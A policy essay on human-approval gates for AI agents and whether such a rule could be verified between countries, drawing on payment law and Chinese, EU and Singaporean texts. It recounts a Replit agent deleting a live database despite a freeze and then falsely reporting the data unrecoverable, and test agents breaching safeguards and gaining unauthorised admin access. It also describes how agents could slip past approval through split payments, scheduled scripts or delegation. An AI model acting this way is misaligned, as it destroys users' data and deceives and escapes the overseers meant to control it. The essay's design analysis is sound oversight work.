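# Human-Approval Requirements for AI Agents as an Internationally Verifiable Norm

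## Approval requirements and the argument for an international norm

An approval requirement for AI agents is a rule that an agent may not take a given kind of action until a person has approved that action. Offices have long applied the same idea by requiring a second signature on large cheques. Some governments and standards bodies now want it for software that can spend money, delete records or issue official decisions without a person operating it. Countries might come to share such a rule, but whether they could check each other's compliance is a separate question.

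An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions through tools or accounts, with little human input at each step. The exact boundary between chatbots and agents is unsettled. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's digital regulator, gives no definition because no consensus exists. It lists common features instead: some independent planning, decision-making and action over several steps towards a goal set by a user. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy, and reserves the term "agentic AI" for groups of agents that work together over longer periods. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed systems, requires only a combination of properties "to some significant degree". This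 vagueness is mostly not a problem for an approval rule, because the rule applies to actions. It would cover an agent sending money from a company's bank account, but not a chatbot drafting the payment order.

An AI agent uses a language model to plan and tools to act. A tool is a small program that, for example, reads a file or sends an instruction to a bank. The model writes a structured request, the software around the model runs it and returns the result, and the model then chooses the next step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats the moment of the request as the natural point to check whether the agent may proceed. The paper cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share built for taking actions.

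IMDA separates an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions let it do) from its autonomy (how far it decides for itself). An approval requirement removes autonomy at chosen points without changing the action-space. For example, the agent can still make a payment, but a person must approve it first.

### How an approval gate works

Suppose a manufacturer in country A uses an AI purchasing agent to keep its factory stocked with parts. The manufacturer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, and the software firm that sold it the agent is the provider. The usual supplier of a valve has run out, so the agent finds a supplier in country B that the manufacturer has never dealt with and prepares to pay it 250,000 euros in advance. The law of country A requires a person to approve such payments.

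An approval gate is a technical checkpoint where the agent waits until a person approves or refuses. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides for programmers, explains the mechanism, which applies almost unchanged to the valve payment.

The agent first prepares a proposal for an exact action. For a payment, the proposal names the payee, account number, amount, invoice and date, whereas "restock valves" or "pay the new supplier" would be too vague. It also lists the facts that must hold for the payment to make sense, such as that nobody has already paid the invoice. Software then checks that the proposal is complete, that the supplier and invoice exist, and that the agent is allowed to request such a payment. The agent stops at this point and must not hold bank credentials that would let it pay anyway, because the approval requirement would then depend on the agent choosing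 to comply.

A person then reviews the proposal. Surapani and colleagues point out that a bare "Allow this action?" is ineffective. A useful prompt shows the operation, its target and details, the sources that influenced the agent, and options besides yes and no, such as approving once or editing the details. In the valve case, the purchasing manager would want to know that the account number came from an email. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests that the deployer can also require the approver to record a reason.

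If the manager approves, the software ties her approval to the proposal she saw. It computes a digest, a short string of characters that changes if anything in the proposal changes, and stores it with her identity, the time, an expiry time and a single-use number. In the UT Austin code, the approval lasts fifteen minutes. Just before paying, the system computes the digest again and rechecks the listed facts. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) explains that these checks are needed because software builds an agent's action in several stages, so an approval may cover an earlier version than the final one. Suppose an email with "corrected" bank details arrives four minutes after the manager approves, as in a common kind of invoice fraud, and the agent updates the order. The digests no longer match, so the system stops the payment and sends the manager a new request.

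If everything matches, the system executes the payment and writes a receipt recording what the manager approved, what the system rechecked and what then happened at the bank. UT Austin teaches programmers to check the receipt against the outside world, because an agent's own report is not evidence. What such a record can prove to a third party depends on the design of the log. Under the UT Austin design, silence from an unavailable operator counts as refusal, and IMDA likewise recommends denying the action by default when human supervisors cannot be reached.

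The slides also include a real accident in which nearly all of this was missing. In July 2025 SaaStr, a business building an application on the coding platform Replit, had repeatedly told the agent to freeze the code. On the ninth day the agent ran a command that deleted records on about 1,200 executives and as many companies from the live database. It then falsely reported that nobody could restore the data. The freeze existed only in the agent's instructions, one credential gave access to both the test system and the live one, and no human saw the command before it ran.

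### Approval, oversight, review and standing authorisation

Human oversight is the wider duty to let people monitor, intervene in and stop a system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition on monitoring and intervening, and divides the work into several layers: a radiologist who corrects one AI-written report, a developer who watches for drift over many cases, and a compliance officer who orders retraining. A company could do all of this well without anyone approving the system's actions in advance.

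*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks agents by the role they leave to the user. An "approver" gets a request before the agent takes a consequential action. An "observer" has only activity logs and an emergency off switch. An observer at the manufacturer might find the valve payment in the log a second after the money had gone. An approval gate holds consequential actions while the responsible person is asleep, whereas a stop button lets them go ahead.

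Review afterwards can still catch a bad pattern or establish who was at fault, but as Surapani and colleagues note, logging after execution can't prevent an irreversible effect. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes another arrangement, the escalation trigger, which lets the agent run freely until a risk signal halts it. A trigger based on a plain fact about the action, such as a payment above 100,000 euros, is equivalent to an approval gate. But if the signal is the system's confidence in its own plan, the trigger won't halt an agent that is confidently wrong.

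Standing authorisation is permission given once for a range of later actions. Of the related concepts, it is the hardest to tell from approval, because a person does approve something. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a specification for purchases by agents, has separate signed documents for approval and standing authorisation. A "cart mandate" records the user's explicit approval of exact items, while an "intent mandate" lets the agent buy within set limits while the user is away. When the user is present, AP2 works much like the gate above. She sees the final checkout, a hash (the same device as the digest) ties the payment to that checkout, and a signed receipt follows. But suppose the manufacturer's finance director had signed an intent mandate in January for any parts order up to 300,000 euros. The agent could then pay the new supplier in June without anyone having looked at that supplier.

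Standing authorisation can still be an effective control. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company in IMDA's case studies, runs its payroll through an agent. Before each monthly cycle, the human resources director signs a credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use and caps the total transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits. This is standing authorisation because the director signs before the agent has calculated the total, but it is plausibly safer than having a tired manager approve the salaries one at a time.

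Another case in the same guidance shows how easily approval of one action can extend to others the user has not yet seen. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, asks for the user's approval before it edits files, and that approval lasts for the rest of the session. Approval to run a command can be permanent for that project or command. Two countries could therefore pass laws with the same wording, "human approval required", and one would get a decision on every payment while the other got a single approval at the start of the year.

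### What an international norm could be for

Agents work online, so their mistakes and misuse cross borders easily. Partnership on AI's *AI Agents & Global Governance*, a paper on existing international law and norms, concludes from this that national regulation is not enough. *Governing AI Agents Globally*, a shorter piece from the same organisation in Just Security, argues that states already owe one another some care over the agents they let people build and run on their territory, though it grants that this duty is arguable. It calls for sufficient human oversight of high-stakes decisions, but concedes that no central body enforces international law.

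Governments and UN bodies took up AI agents in 2026, but their initiatives so far do not deal directly with approval requirements. On 9 July the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's digital agency, launched a focus group to keep agents identifiable, accountable and under meaningful human control. The agency uses such groups to gather experts before any formal standard exists (Constantin, 2026, *UN’s digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy*). Eight days later, China's internet regulator and other organisations proposed a non-binding initiative to develop common identification methods, interfaces and standards for agents (CADE, *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents*).

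In September, the UN's scientific panel on AI issued a warning, reported in Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). During a test that OpenAI had started, agents had got past the testing safeguards, gained administrator access without permission and hacked the online platform HuggingFace. The panel did not settle whether current safeguards would still hold against agents that can work out how the safeguards operate and look for ways past them. An approval gate is one such safeguard, and it works only if the agent cannot get around it.

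A shared approval requirement could serve different purposes that require very different amounts of verification. Verification means that an outside party checks whether someone is keeping a rule, using evidence it has reason to trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes it similarly, as anything that makes one side more confident that the other is keeping the agreement, usually because it would reveal a breach.

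The least demanding purpose is regulatory convergence, in which separate jurisdictions come to require much the same thing. If countries A and B each require human approval for large payments by agents, and each polices its own companies, the provider of a purchasing agent can build one approval step for both markets. B only needs to read A's law, and perhaps to hear that somebody enforces it, so it needs no evidence from inside A.

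Mutual recognition requires more, because each jurisdiction agrees to accept the other's tests, certificates or inspections in place of its own. Suppose B's law requires the supplier's bank to ask for proof of human approval before it accepts a large payment from a foreign agent. Under mutual recognition, a certificate from A for the manufacturer's gate would be enough. To justify relying on A's inspectors, B would need to see their methods, have some spot checks done and keep the right to suspend the arrangement. It would not need to examine the valve payment. Both governments want the trade to go through, so B's main concern would be careless work.

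A confidence-building measure is a step, such as notification or data exchange, that rivals take to reduce the risk of misreading each other. Suppose two states, A and B, distrust each other, and AI agents in A send a flood of strange payment orders to B's banks. B's government would want to know whether anyone in A decided on this. A pledge by A that people approve such actions would help B answer that question, if B had reason to believe the pledge.

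How much verification that takes depends on how much B relies on it. An exchange of information needs hardly any, and Brookings, the American think tank, has published advice that talks between the United States and China should begin there, leaving red lines until gradual confidence-building has restored a minimum of trust. A promise on which a state would stake its security needs the most. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes opponents that may spend billions of dollars on defeating the checks. Its subject is the development of powerful AI, where a state could gain far more by cheating than it would on a valve order, but a rival that cheats deliberately is still a different problem from a careless inspector.

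### The argument in five premises

The full case for an internationally verifiable approval requirement can be put as an argument from five premises.

1. States can agree which actions the rule covers. A and B would both have to count an advance payment of 250,000 euros to an unknown supplier as a consequential action, one whose cost, irreversibility or effect on others is large enough for a rule to single it out.
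2. Approval secures real human judgement. The purchasing manager weighs the payment and could refuse it, and her click reflects that.
3. Compliance leaves evidence. Someone who arrives months later can find out from the records that a person approved this payment before it ran, and that no payment went round the gate.
4. An outsider can check that evidence at tolerable cost to secrecy. Here there is a trade-off, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes for verification systems in general: the more information a system gives out, the clearer the picture for the inspector and the greater the risk of a leak. The manufacturer's payment records would show B's inspectors its prices and suppliers too.
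5. Rivals gain by keeping the rule. Country A has to be better off with its agents waiting for approval, delays included, than it would be if it broke the rule quietly while B kept it.

If all five premises hold, states could adopt the rule, check one another's compliance and expect the rule to last. But some premises can hold while others fail. For example, a log might prove that the manager clicked at 10:02 without showing whether she had read the proposal. An inspector could then verify compliance even if no human judgement had been exercised.

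The purposes also don't all depend on the same premises. Convergence requires that countries agree on which actions are covered and that the approvals be worth having. The evidence only has to satisfy each country's own regulator, which can demand documents and enter buildings where a foreign inspector can't. Mutual recognition adds verification by outsiders, but in a mild form, since both governments want it to succeed. Only a pledge between rivals requires every premise, including outside verification that works against a state trying to defeat it.

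## Which agent actions count as consequential

Most people would want a manager to review the 250,000-euro valve payment before it goes out. But a shared rule can't just refer to "consequential actions", because two countries would define that term differently and could both claim to comply. The first premise therefore requires a definition that lets an inspector from country B reach the same answer about an action in country A as A's regulator. The inspector can check records and facts, but usually can't know what the manufacturer intended.

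### Six possible criteria

Money at stake is the easiest criterion to apply. The amount, payee and date are in the bank's records, and the reason for the payment doesn't matter. The law still has to specify which amount counts. If an agent pays 250,000 euros as the first instalment on a two-million-euro contract, a one-million-euro threshold would cover the contract but not the payment. A bigger weakness is that many serious actions, such as deleting a customer database, cost little or nothing.

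Irreversibility is closer to what people fear from agents, but it depends on facts outside the action. A deleted file is recoverable if someone kept a backup, and in the Replit accident the agent was wrong about whether anyone could restore the records. An outsider judging irreversibility wouldn't need to know anyone's intentions, but would need to know whether backups exist or, for a payment, whether the payee will return the money. Legislators could avoid this problem by listing operations that always count as irreversible, such as permanent deletion from a live database. Anyone could apply the list, but it would also delay deletions that a technician could quickly undo.

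Effect on third parties is too vague as a general test. The valve payment affects the new supplier, the old supplier that lost the order, and anyone waiting for the factory's products. A narrower test is whether something leaves the organisation. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) uses this test in a sample policy that requires approval before a high-risk agent takes an "external action". An inspector could check that from email and network records. But the test would not cover a bank's agent lowering the credit limits of ten thousand customers in the bank's own database, because nothing leaves the bank.

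An action has legal effect if it changes somebody's rights or duties, as when an agent signs a contract or refuses a benefit. An outsider needs to know the local law to apply this test, and legal concepts can differ even between neighbouring countries. For example, EU payment rules exclude certain payments made through a "commercial agent", meaning a person or firm that trades on another's behalf. According to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), member states have applied this exclusion very differently, and national civil law typically defines the term. The test probably works best for official decisions, because an authority makes them under a known statute and keeps a file.

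China's policy on agents, published in May 2026, relies partly on sector. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, regulators decide which uses to permit in sensitive sectors and key industries, while everyday entertainment and office work are left largely to self-assessment and industry rules. The policy also sorts decisions into three classes by who may take them, but doesn't list the actions in each. An outsider can easily identify an organisation's sector but can't infer much from it about what an agent is doing. A hospital's agent may be ordering printer paper, while the valve agent, whose work is very like office work, sends 250,000 euros to a stranger. Governments would also disagree about which sectors to list. The Chinese document names media alongside healthcare, transport and public security as sectors for mandatory standards,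 and other governments might well leave media out.

An inspector can check whether an agent has access to critical systems before it has done anything, because access depends on permissions. If the agent holds credentials for a power station's controls, the configuration shows this regardless of the operator's intent. This criterion again requires a list, and a state may not want to tell a rival which of its systems are critical. Access also covers harmless uses such as reading a temperature, so the law would still have to name the operations that need approval.

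None of the six categories requires knowledge of intentions if the law defines each by a plain fact. The money category needs the least extra information, and an existing EU payment rule shows how such a definition works in practice.

### Strong customer authentication

Strong customer authentication is the EU's requirement that payers prove their identity before most electronic payments, using at least two of something they know (a password), something they have (a phone) and something they are (a fingerprint). The EU wrote the rule to prevent fraud and had human payers in mind, not AI agents, but it closely resembles an approval requirement because the payer confirms one exact payment. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), the payer must be aware of the amount and the payee, the resulting code is valid only for that amount and payee, and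 any change to either invalidates it. The digest in an approval gate ties an approval to one exact action in the same way.

A bank may skip authentication for a remote payment of up to 30 euros, such as an online purchase, if the payer's earlier remote payments since her last authentication total no more than 100 euros or number no more than five.

In the recitals, which set out the regulation's reasons, the European Commission justifies such exemptions by low risk and convenience. It wants more cautious thresholds online than in shops because the payer is not physically present. The recitals don't mention splitting a large payment into small ones, but a running limit obviously guards against it. Without one, a thief or a badly behaved agent could make any number of 30-euro payments.

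The limits still allow an agent to make most of a split purchase without the payer's confirmation. For example, an agent might split a 600-euro purchase into twenty payments of 30 euros, starting just after an authentication. If the bank counts euros, the fifth payment is the first to need authentication, because the four before it total 120 euros. The count then starts again, so the payer has to confirm the fifth, tenth, fifteenth and twentieth payments, which cover 120 of the 600 euros. If the bank counts payments instead, the wording of the regulation requires her to confirm only the seventh and fourteenth.

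The result also depends on whose payments count towards the limit. A bank with many family accounts asked the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU's banking regulator, about this. The EBA answered in *Application of the Low Value Transaction Limits* that the account holder and everyone she authorises share one limit, but that banks calculate it separately for each payment instrument. With five cards and four payments on each, the agent could spend the whole 600 euros under the low-value exemption without a single authentication, though the bank could still ask for one and its compulsory fraud monitoring might detect the pattern.

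Two other exemptions matter for agents. The first could cover even a payment as large as the one for the valve. It exempts companies that pay through dedicated corporate systems from strong customer authentication if the authorities are satisfied that those systems are at least as secure. The second relies on the bank's own risk analysis. The amount must be under a ceiling, the bank's fraud rate must be low enough, and its software must have found nothing abnormal in such things as the payer's spending, device or location. An outsider can check a 30-euro limit with little more than the payment records, but can't tell from the payment alone whether the bank was entitled to use this second exemption. The European Commission therefore requires a yearly audit of the method and the fraud rates, with an external auditor in the first year and at least every three years after that.

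The EU is replacing the law behind these rules. The Council adopted its position on a new Payment Services Regulation on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0. A few days later, Berryman (2026) noted in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that Parliament's second reading, signature and publication were still to come. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported in *Ue* that the regulation's measures will start to apply 18 to 21 months after publication, which means May 2028 at the earliest. The detailed requirements may change again, because the EBA will also write new technical standards, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *PSD3 and the Payment Services Regulation*.

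### Split payments and harmless steps

Suppose country A requires approval for payments by agents above 100,000 euros. A purchasing agent proposes a 250,000-euro payment, but the manager is away, so the approval gate blocks it. The agent then sends twenty payments of 12,500 euros each. This could happen without anyone planning it. Kaptein and colleagues warn that constraints can push agents onto paths that no one anticipated, and smaller payments are a fairly natural way to finish the task. In that case, a ban on splitting payments "in order to avoid approval" might not apply, because no person had that purpose.

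A running total avoids the question of purpose. A's law could add up everything the manufacturer's agents pay to one payee within thirty days. This leaves three gaps, because the supplier may have two companies, the manufacturer may have several accounts, and the agent can wait until day 31. A total across all payees would close the first gap, but a busy factory would reach the threshold every morning with ordinary invoices. Approving payments in batches would then help, and EU payment law already permits this, with one authentication code tied to the batch total and the specified payees.

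Limits on the combined effect of many actions are not yet standard for agents. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and name the lack of such limits as one of two main unresolved gaps in agent authorisation. The other is enforcement while the agent is running.

A running total works for euros because they add up, but other steps combine in ways that a sum can't measure. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a database and then sends an email to an outside address. Each step may be innocent on its own, but together they could leak confidential data. In another of their examples, a bank separates its advisers from its traders to keep secrets about pending deals from reaching the trading desk. An advisory agent reads about a deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent. Each agent acts within its own permissions, yet restricted information may have crossed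 the barrier.

The paper defines a function, π(A, P, s, Σ), that gives the probability that a proposed action breaks a policy. *A* is the agent, *P* the path (all the steps it has taken so far), *s* the proposed next action, and *Σ* a shared record of what the organisation's other agents have done. A rule such as "payments above 100,000 euros need approval" depends only on *s*. A rule of this kind gives the same result for an email whether or not the agent has already opened confidential files. One sample policy also uses the path. When the agent tries to send data outside the organisation, the policy divides the highest sensitivity level the agent has accessed by the top of the scale, so an email scores 0.8 after the agent has opened a file at level 4 of 5, and 0 if it has opened no sensitive files.

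Requiring human approval doesn't fix a rule that ignores the steps leading up to an action. Kaptein and colleagues note that someone can manipulate an agent into reaching the approval stage through a series of seemingly harmless steps, and that the violation may already have happened by then. If the approver sees only the email the agent wants to send, she has no reason to refuse it.

Path-based policies are hard to share between countries, however. Each organisation assigns its own sensitivity levels. The combined score also depends on how many policies an organisation runs, because it is the probability of breaking at least one of them. An action that scores 0.1 on each of four policies has a combined score of about 0.34, and a fifth such policy raises it to 0.41. If approval is required from 0.4, a company with five of these policies would need approval for an action that a company with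 four could take without it. An auditor with the complete path, the shared record and the policies could reproduce every score, but the organisation would have to hand over nearly everything the agent has read and done.

The evidence for the approach is also thin. The paper reports no experiments, and its authors are affiliated with a company that is building such a system. They say that nobody yet has enough data to turn the scores into real probabilities. They also assume that current agents don't plan around the controls, and they call this assumption fragile. The test incident that the UN's scientific panel described makes it look more fragile.

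### Code that runs later, and agents abroad

Suppose the purchasing agent writes a short program on Monday and schedules it to pay the supplier a week later. Nothing on Monday needs approval, because saving a program is not a payment. When the payment goes out, no agent is running, and a law about "actions by AI agents" may not cover an ordinary script. The underlying weakness, according to Kaptein and colleagues, is that a control system that treats running a script as one step can't detect violations inside it. They suggest a closed environment that exposes every operation to the controls, but regard the engineering as an open problem.

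Approving the script on Monday would be a poor substitute for approving the payment itself, because the account details could change during the week. A better rule would define the covered action by its effect, as any payment above the threshold made by software that an agent wrote or started. If the bank credentials are behind the approval gate, as in the UT Austin design, the script has to pass the same check as the agent. The inspector still has to trace the script back to an agent to show that the rule applied. Covering all automated payments would avoid that work, but it would also include payroll programs that companies have used for decades.

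Delegation across a border is harder. The manufacturer's agent might ask a broker's agent in country B to find and buy the valves. If the broker pays from its own account and bills monthly, the invoice may reach A's gate weeks after the purchase. B may have no approval requirement, or a threshold of a million. Surapani and colleagues treat delegation as a chain from the human through the deployer and its agents to the tool, in which authority should only shrink. On that principle, the broker's agent could have no more freedom than the manufacturer gave its own agent. But somebody has to communicate that limit across the border and enforce it there. Kaptein and colleagues' framework covers only a single organisation, and even there it leaves open how much a main agent should learn about the steps its sub-agent took.

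A could treat delegation as consequential whenever the other agent might go on to take a covered action. An inspector could apply that rule using the manufacturer's own records. But the manager would then be approving a purchase before anyone knew the supplier or the price, which amounts to a standing authorisation. For her to decide on the exact payment, B's agent would have to send the final proposal back to her, and A can't ensure that unless B has a compatible rule.

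### Standing authorisations and emergencies

If a standing authorisation is broad enough, an agent can comply with the approval rule without anyone reviewing its individual actions. On a loose reading, the finance director's January permission counts as approval of the valve payment. Even a carefully written policy can have this flaw. The sample policy on external actions from Kaptein and colleagues checks whether an approval appears anywhere earlier in the path, so approval of one email would also let the next ten through.

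EU payment law restricts standing permissions by their content. For recurring payments, the payer authenticates once, and later payments are exempt if the amount and payee stay the same. The payer can also authenticate a list of trusted payees, and payments to them are exempt whatever the amount. A rule for agents could accept a standing permission only if it named the payees, capped the total and expired on a fixed date. An outsider could check this from the document alone. The January permission would fail because it names no supplier, while the payroll credential from IMDA's case studies might pass. The rule would also need to limit how high the cap could be, or companies could write in an enormous one.

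In an emergency, waiting for approval may cause harm. Suppose an agent that protects a hospital's network finds malicious software spreading at three in the morning, and the quickest defence is to disconnect a group of servers. If nobody answers the approval request and the approval system treats silence as refusal, the software will keep spreading.

An exception for "urgent" actions would be easy to abuse, because an operator can nearly always claim afterwards that an action seemed urgent, and an inspector would have to judge whether the operator believed it. Payment law avoids this problem by basing an exemption on the type of terminal and payment. Banks may skip authentication for transport fares and parking at unattended terminals, partly to avoid queues and possible accidents at toll gates, according to the European Commission, but drivers don't have to prove that waiting was dangerous.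 A law on agents could similarly list protective actions, such as disconnecting a machine or freezing a payment, that an agent may take at once if the deployer reports them within a day. The list will sometimes allow a harmful action, such as disconnecting a server that a patient's treatment depends on, or omit one that would have helped.

### Definitions that countries could share

Numbers and named operations are the best candidates for defining consequential actions. The United Kingdom's low-value exemption, set out in *Article 16 Low-value transactions* (2021) from the FCA, the British financial regulator, has the same structure as the EU's, with limits of 25 pounds, 85 pounds and five payments. The remaining disagreements can be as small as whether banks and card schemes may use rounded equivalents in other currencies, a question recorded in the EBA's *Currency conversion of the EUR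 thresholds contained in the RTS*. Britain inherited its rule from the EU, so this is weak evidence that rivals would agree on a number, but it does show that the definition can work under a separate regulator. The term "commercial agent" hardly worked even inside the EU.

A shared definition could therefore cover payments that total more than a fixed sum in a month across all of the payer's accounts. It could also cover permanent deletion from live databases above a certain size, listed types of official decision, and listed operations on industrial controls. The definition would have to include cases where an agent could cause one of these through a script or another agent, although cross-border delegation would remain hard to check.

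The list could also include some simple sequences of actions. Kaptein and colleagues expect most policies to be yes-or-no tests, such as whether a certain kind of step has already occurred. Two countries could agree, for example, that an agent that has opened medical records needs approval before it sends anything outside the hospital. This rule is precise enough for an inspector to check, but it would also hold up thousands of appointment reminders. How tired reviewers would handle those requests is a separate and serious question.

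Precise rules also miss some harmful actions. A payment of 99,000 euros to a fraudster would go through without approval, as would any damaging sequence of actions that nobody had listed. Fixed sums also become outdated. The EU has amended its regulation twice, but the 30-euro limit still has its 2018 wording. States could put the figures in an annex that they review regularly. They could also keep a broader clause in their own law for "other actions with serious effects", which domestic courts could interpret, but two governments could not use such a clause to check each other's compliance. The first premise is therefore plausible for a short list of actions, but not for consequential actions in general.

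## What national rules and international texts now require

Countries could agree more easily on a short list of precisely defined actions if they already had similar laws, but they mostly have similar advice. By late 2026 China, Singapore and a group of five English-speaking countries had all published non-binding texts that favour human approval or authorisation for some agent actions. A few binding rules require a person to decide or confirm something before anyone acts on a computer's output, but they are much narrower, and legislators wrote most of them without AI agents in mind.

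### China

The Implementation Opinions on agents of 8 May 2026 come closest to an official scheme of approval tiers, meaning classes of actions that a rule treats alike. In Geopolitechs' translation, clause 6 distinguishes decisions reserved for users, decisions that require a user's authorisation, and decisions the agent may take on its own.

The second tier's wording allows something weaker than approval of each action. The same clause requires agents to stay within the "scope of user authorization", and people normally set a scope in advance. The finance director's January permission would plausibly be enough for the valve payment, because the clause doesn't require the user to have seen the payee or the amount.

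Users must also keep the right to know what an agent does autonomously, and the final say over it. How much these rights protect users depends on when they find out what the agent has done. They can withdraw a draft contract, for example, but can do very little once money has gone to a fraudster.

It is also unclear who counts as the "user." The Opinions encourage agents that assist with administrative approvals, such as permits. If one of these agents turns down a shopkeeper's application, the user could be the official who runs the agent or the shopkeeper who applied through it. A rule meant to ensure that a person at the authority makes the decision would have to refer to the official, not just the "user."

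Clause 7 is tentative about records. The agencies want to "explore" blockchain (a shared ledger whose entries are hard to alter later) and related technologies to make agents' behaviour traceable in key settings. The clause does not list what a record must contain, set a retention period or require anyone to name the person who authorised an action. Clause 11 is firmer, since it provides for filing, testing and product recalls in sensitive sectors. But these measures are to follow existing laws, regulations and security standards, so a company has to consult those to find out what it must do.

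The official text of the Opinions has no effective date and no penalties, so it doesn't support some commentary's description of them as enforceable since July 2026. Most of its sentences set tasks for the authorities, such as speeding up research into policies and regulations. In the official questions and answers that accompany Geopolitechs' translation, the internet regulator says the next steps are to improve supporting policies and coordinate the agencies. An official in Sinocism's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) calls the document a concrete measure to carry out the government's "AI+" initiative. That initiative aims to raise adoption of agents and similar products above 70 percent by 2027, so the Opinions are at least as much about spreading agents as about restraining them. Xinhua, the state news agency, uses the term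 "implementation guidelines" in its report *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026).

By contrast, five Chinese government departments issued binding rules in April on AI services that imitate a human personality and build an emotional bond with the user. The Japanese translation, City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), has an order number (21), a date of issue (10 April) and a date of entry into force (15 July). Jiang (2026), in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*, reported the same July date. The mistake about the Opinions probably comes from these rules, and it is easy to make because commentators tend to discuss the texts together. Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, for example, groups AI ethics, agents and human-like AI as three regulatory developments of July 2026.

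China issued a separate, more technical document on agents that month. On 1 July the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, adopted security guidelines for deploying and using agents, after a consultation from 31 March to 15 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines*. MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026) lists four main demands: organisations should assess an agent's security before using it, harden the system before deployment, strictly control its permissions throughout, and securely erase all its data when they retire it. Permission controls limit what an agent can do, but they don't by themselves require a person to approve any particular action.

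The demand for erasure could also hinder verification. If the manufacturer retires its purchasing agent in September and wipes everything, an inspector who arrives in October may find no record of who approved the valve payment. The manufacturer would need to keep approval records outside the agent and treat them as separate from the agent's data.

The guidelines are not binding, although MLex uses the word "requires" for these demands. Morrison Foerster classes them with TC260's practice guides, which give practical guidance "rather than binding regulation". In the foreword to another guide, *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), TC260 similarly describes the series as a way to publicise cybersecurity law and standards and offer guidance on practice. Voluntary standards still matter in China because regulators increasingly use them as benchmarks when enforcing the law, according to Legal 500's *Legal Landscapes*.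 A company whose agent had leaked customer data would therefore find it hard to justify having skipped the security assessment.

The third Chinese text covers payments. On 24 August the state-backed payment association released what Caixin's *China Pioneers ‘Know Your Agent’ Rules for AI Payments* (2026) calls the country's first industry guidelines for payments by agents. The association calls the document a convention, but it is an industry text, not a treaty. It introduces a "know your agent" mechanism, a name that echoes the "know your customer" checks banks use to establish who their clients are. Identifying agents helps with an approval rule, because a bank can't check whether a person approved an agent's payment if it doesn't know that an agent is paying, but it doesn't show that anyone approved the payment. The central bank guided the association's work. Four days after the release,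 Caixin's *AI Agent Payment Risks Catch PBOC’s Eye* (2026) reported that the central bank was urging the financial sector to establish unified rules and standards for agents, which suggests it did not think the convention had settled the matter.

China may issue more rules and guidance. Over the summer, TC260 consulted on another guide, which covers the security of agents' interactions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation*. A general AI law is on the national legislature's work plans for 2025 and 2026, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* reports that no official draft has appeared.

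### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is binding and carries heavy fines, but it has no separate category for agents. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which the Act identifies mostly by their use. The listed uses include recruitment, credit scoring, access to public benefits, border control and the safety of critical infrastructure. Buying valves is not listed, so the articles on oversight and logs would not normally apply to the manufacturer's purchasing agent, however large the payment.

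Article 14 requires human oversight of systems on the list. The provider must build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties do not require human approval, because a trained employee who only watches the results and can step in would satisfy them.

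Article 14(5) goes further for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, typically by comparing faces on camera with a database. If such a system matches a face in railway station footage to a missing person's photograph, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This comes closer to mandatory approval than anything else in the Act. Under Article 12, the log must show when someone used the system, which database it searched, what input produced the match and who verified it.

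Even so, the two people only have to confirm that the face belongs to the missing person. Article 14(5) doesn't require them to approve what happens next, so an agent could notify the family, alert the police in three countries or lock the station doors on the strength of that confirmation. An equivalent rule for a purchasing agent would require two employees to confirm that the supplier exists, after which the agent could pay it any amount. EU or national law can also waive the two-person check in policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate, and these are the fields where governments most want to use such systems.

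Articles 19 and 26 of the Act require providers and deployers to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. That minimum is short for checking compliance later, since the logs might already have been deleted if a dispute arises in the eighth month.

None of these duties applies yet. In 2026 the EU postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery and medical devices. Until then, the EU's strongest binding rule on the valve payment is strong customer authentication. EU payment law also puts the burden of proof on the bank if a customer denies authorising a payment, so banks have reason to keep the evidence. But authentication proves only that the payer's credentials were present,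 and a company that pays through an exempt corporate system may not need it.

### Singapore, Hong Kong and the five-country guidance

Singapore's framework for agentic AI, which IMDA published in January 2026, gives more guidance than the Chinese or EU texts on which actions should wait for human approval. IMDA advises deployers to set checkpoints for high-stakes actions such as editing sensitive data, for irreversible ones such as permanent deletions and payments, and for unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database unrelated to its task. Users can add their own checkpoints, for instance for purchases above a certain sum. The valve payment would meet at least two of these criteria. But the deployer decides where to set the thresholds, and IMDA attaches no penalty to ignoring the advice.

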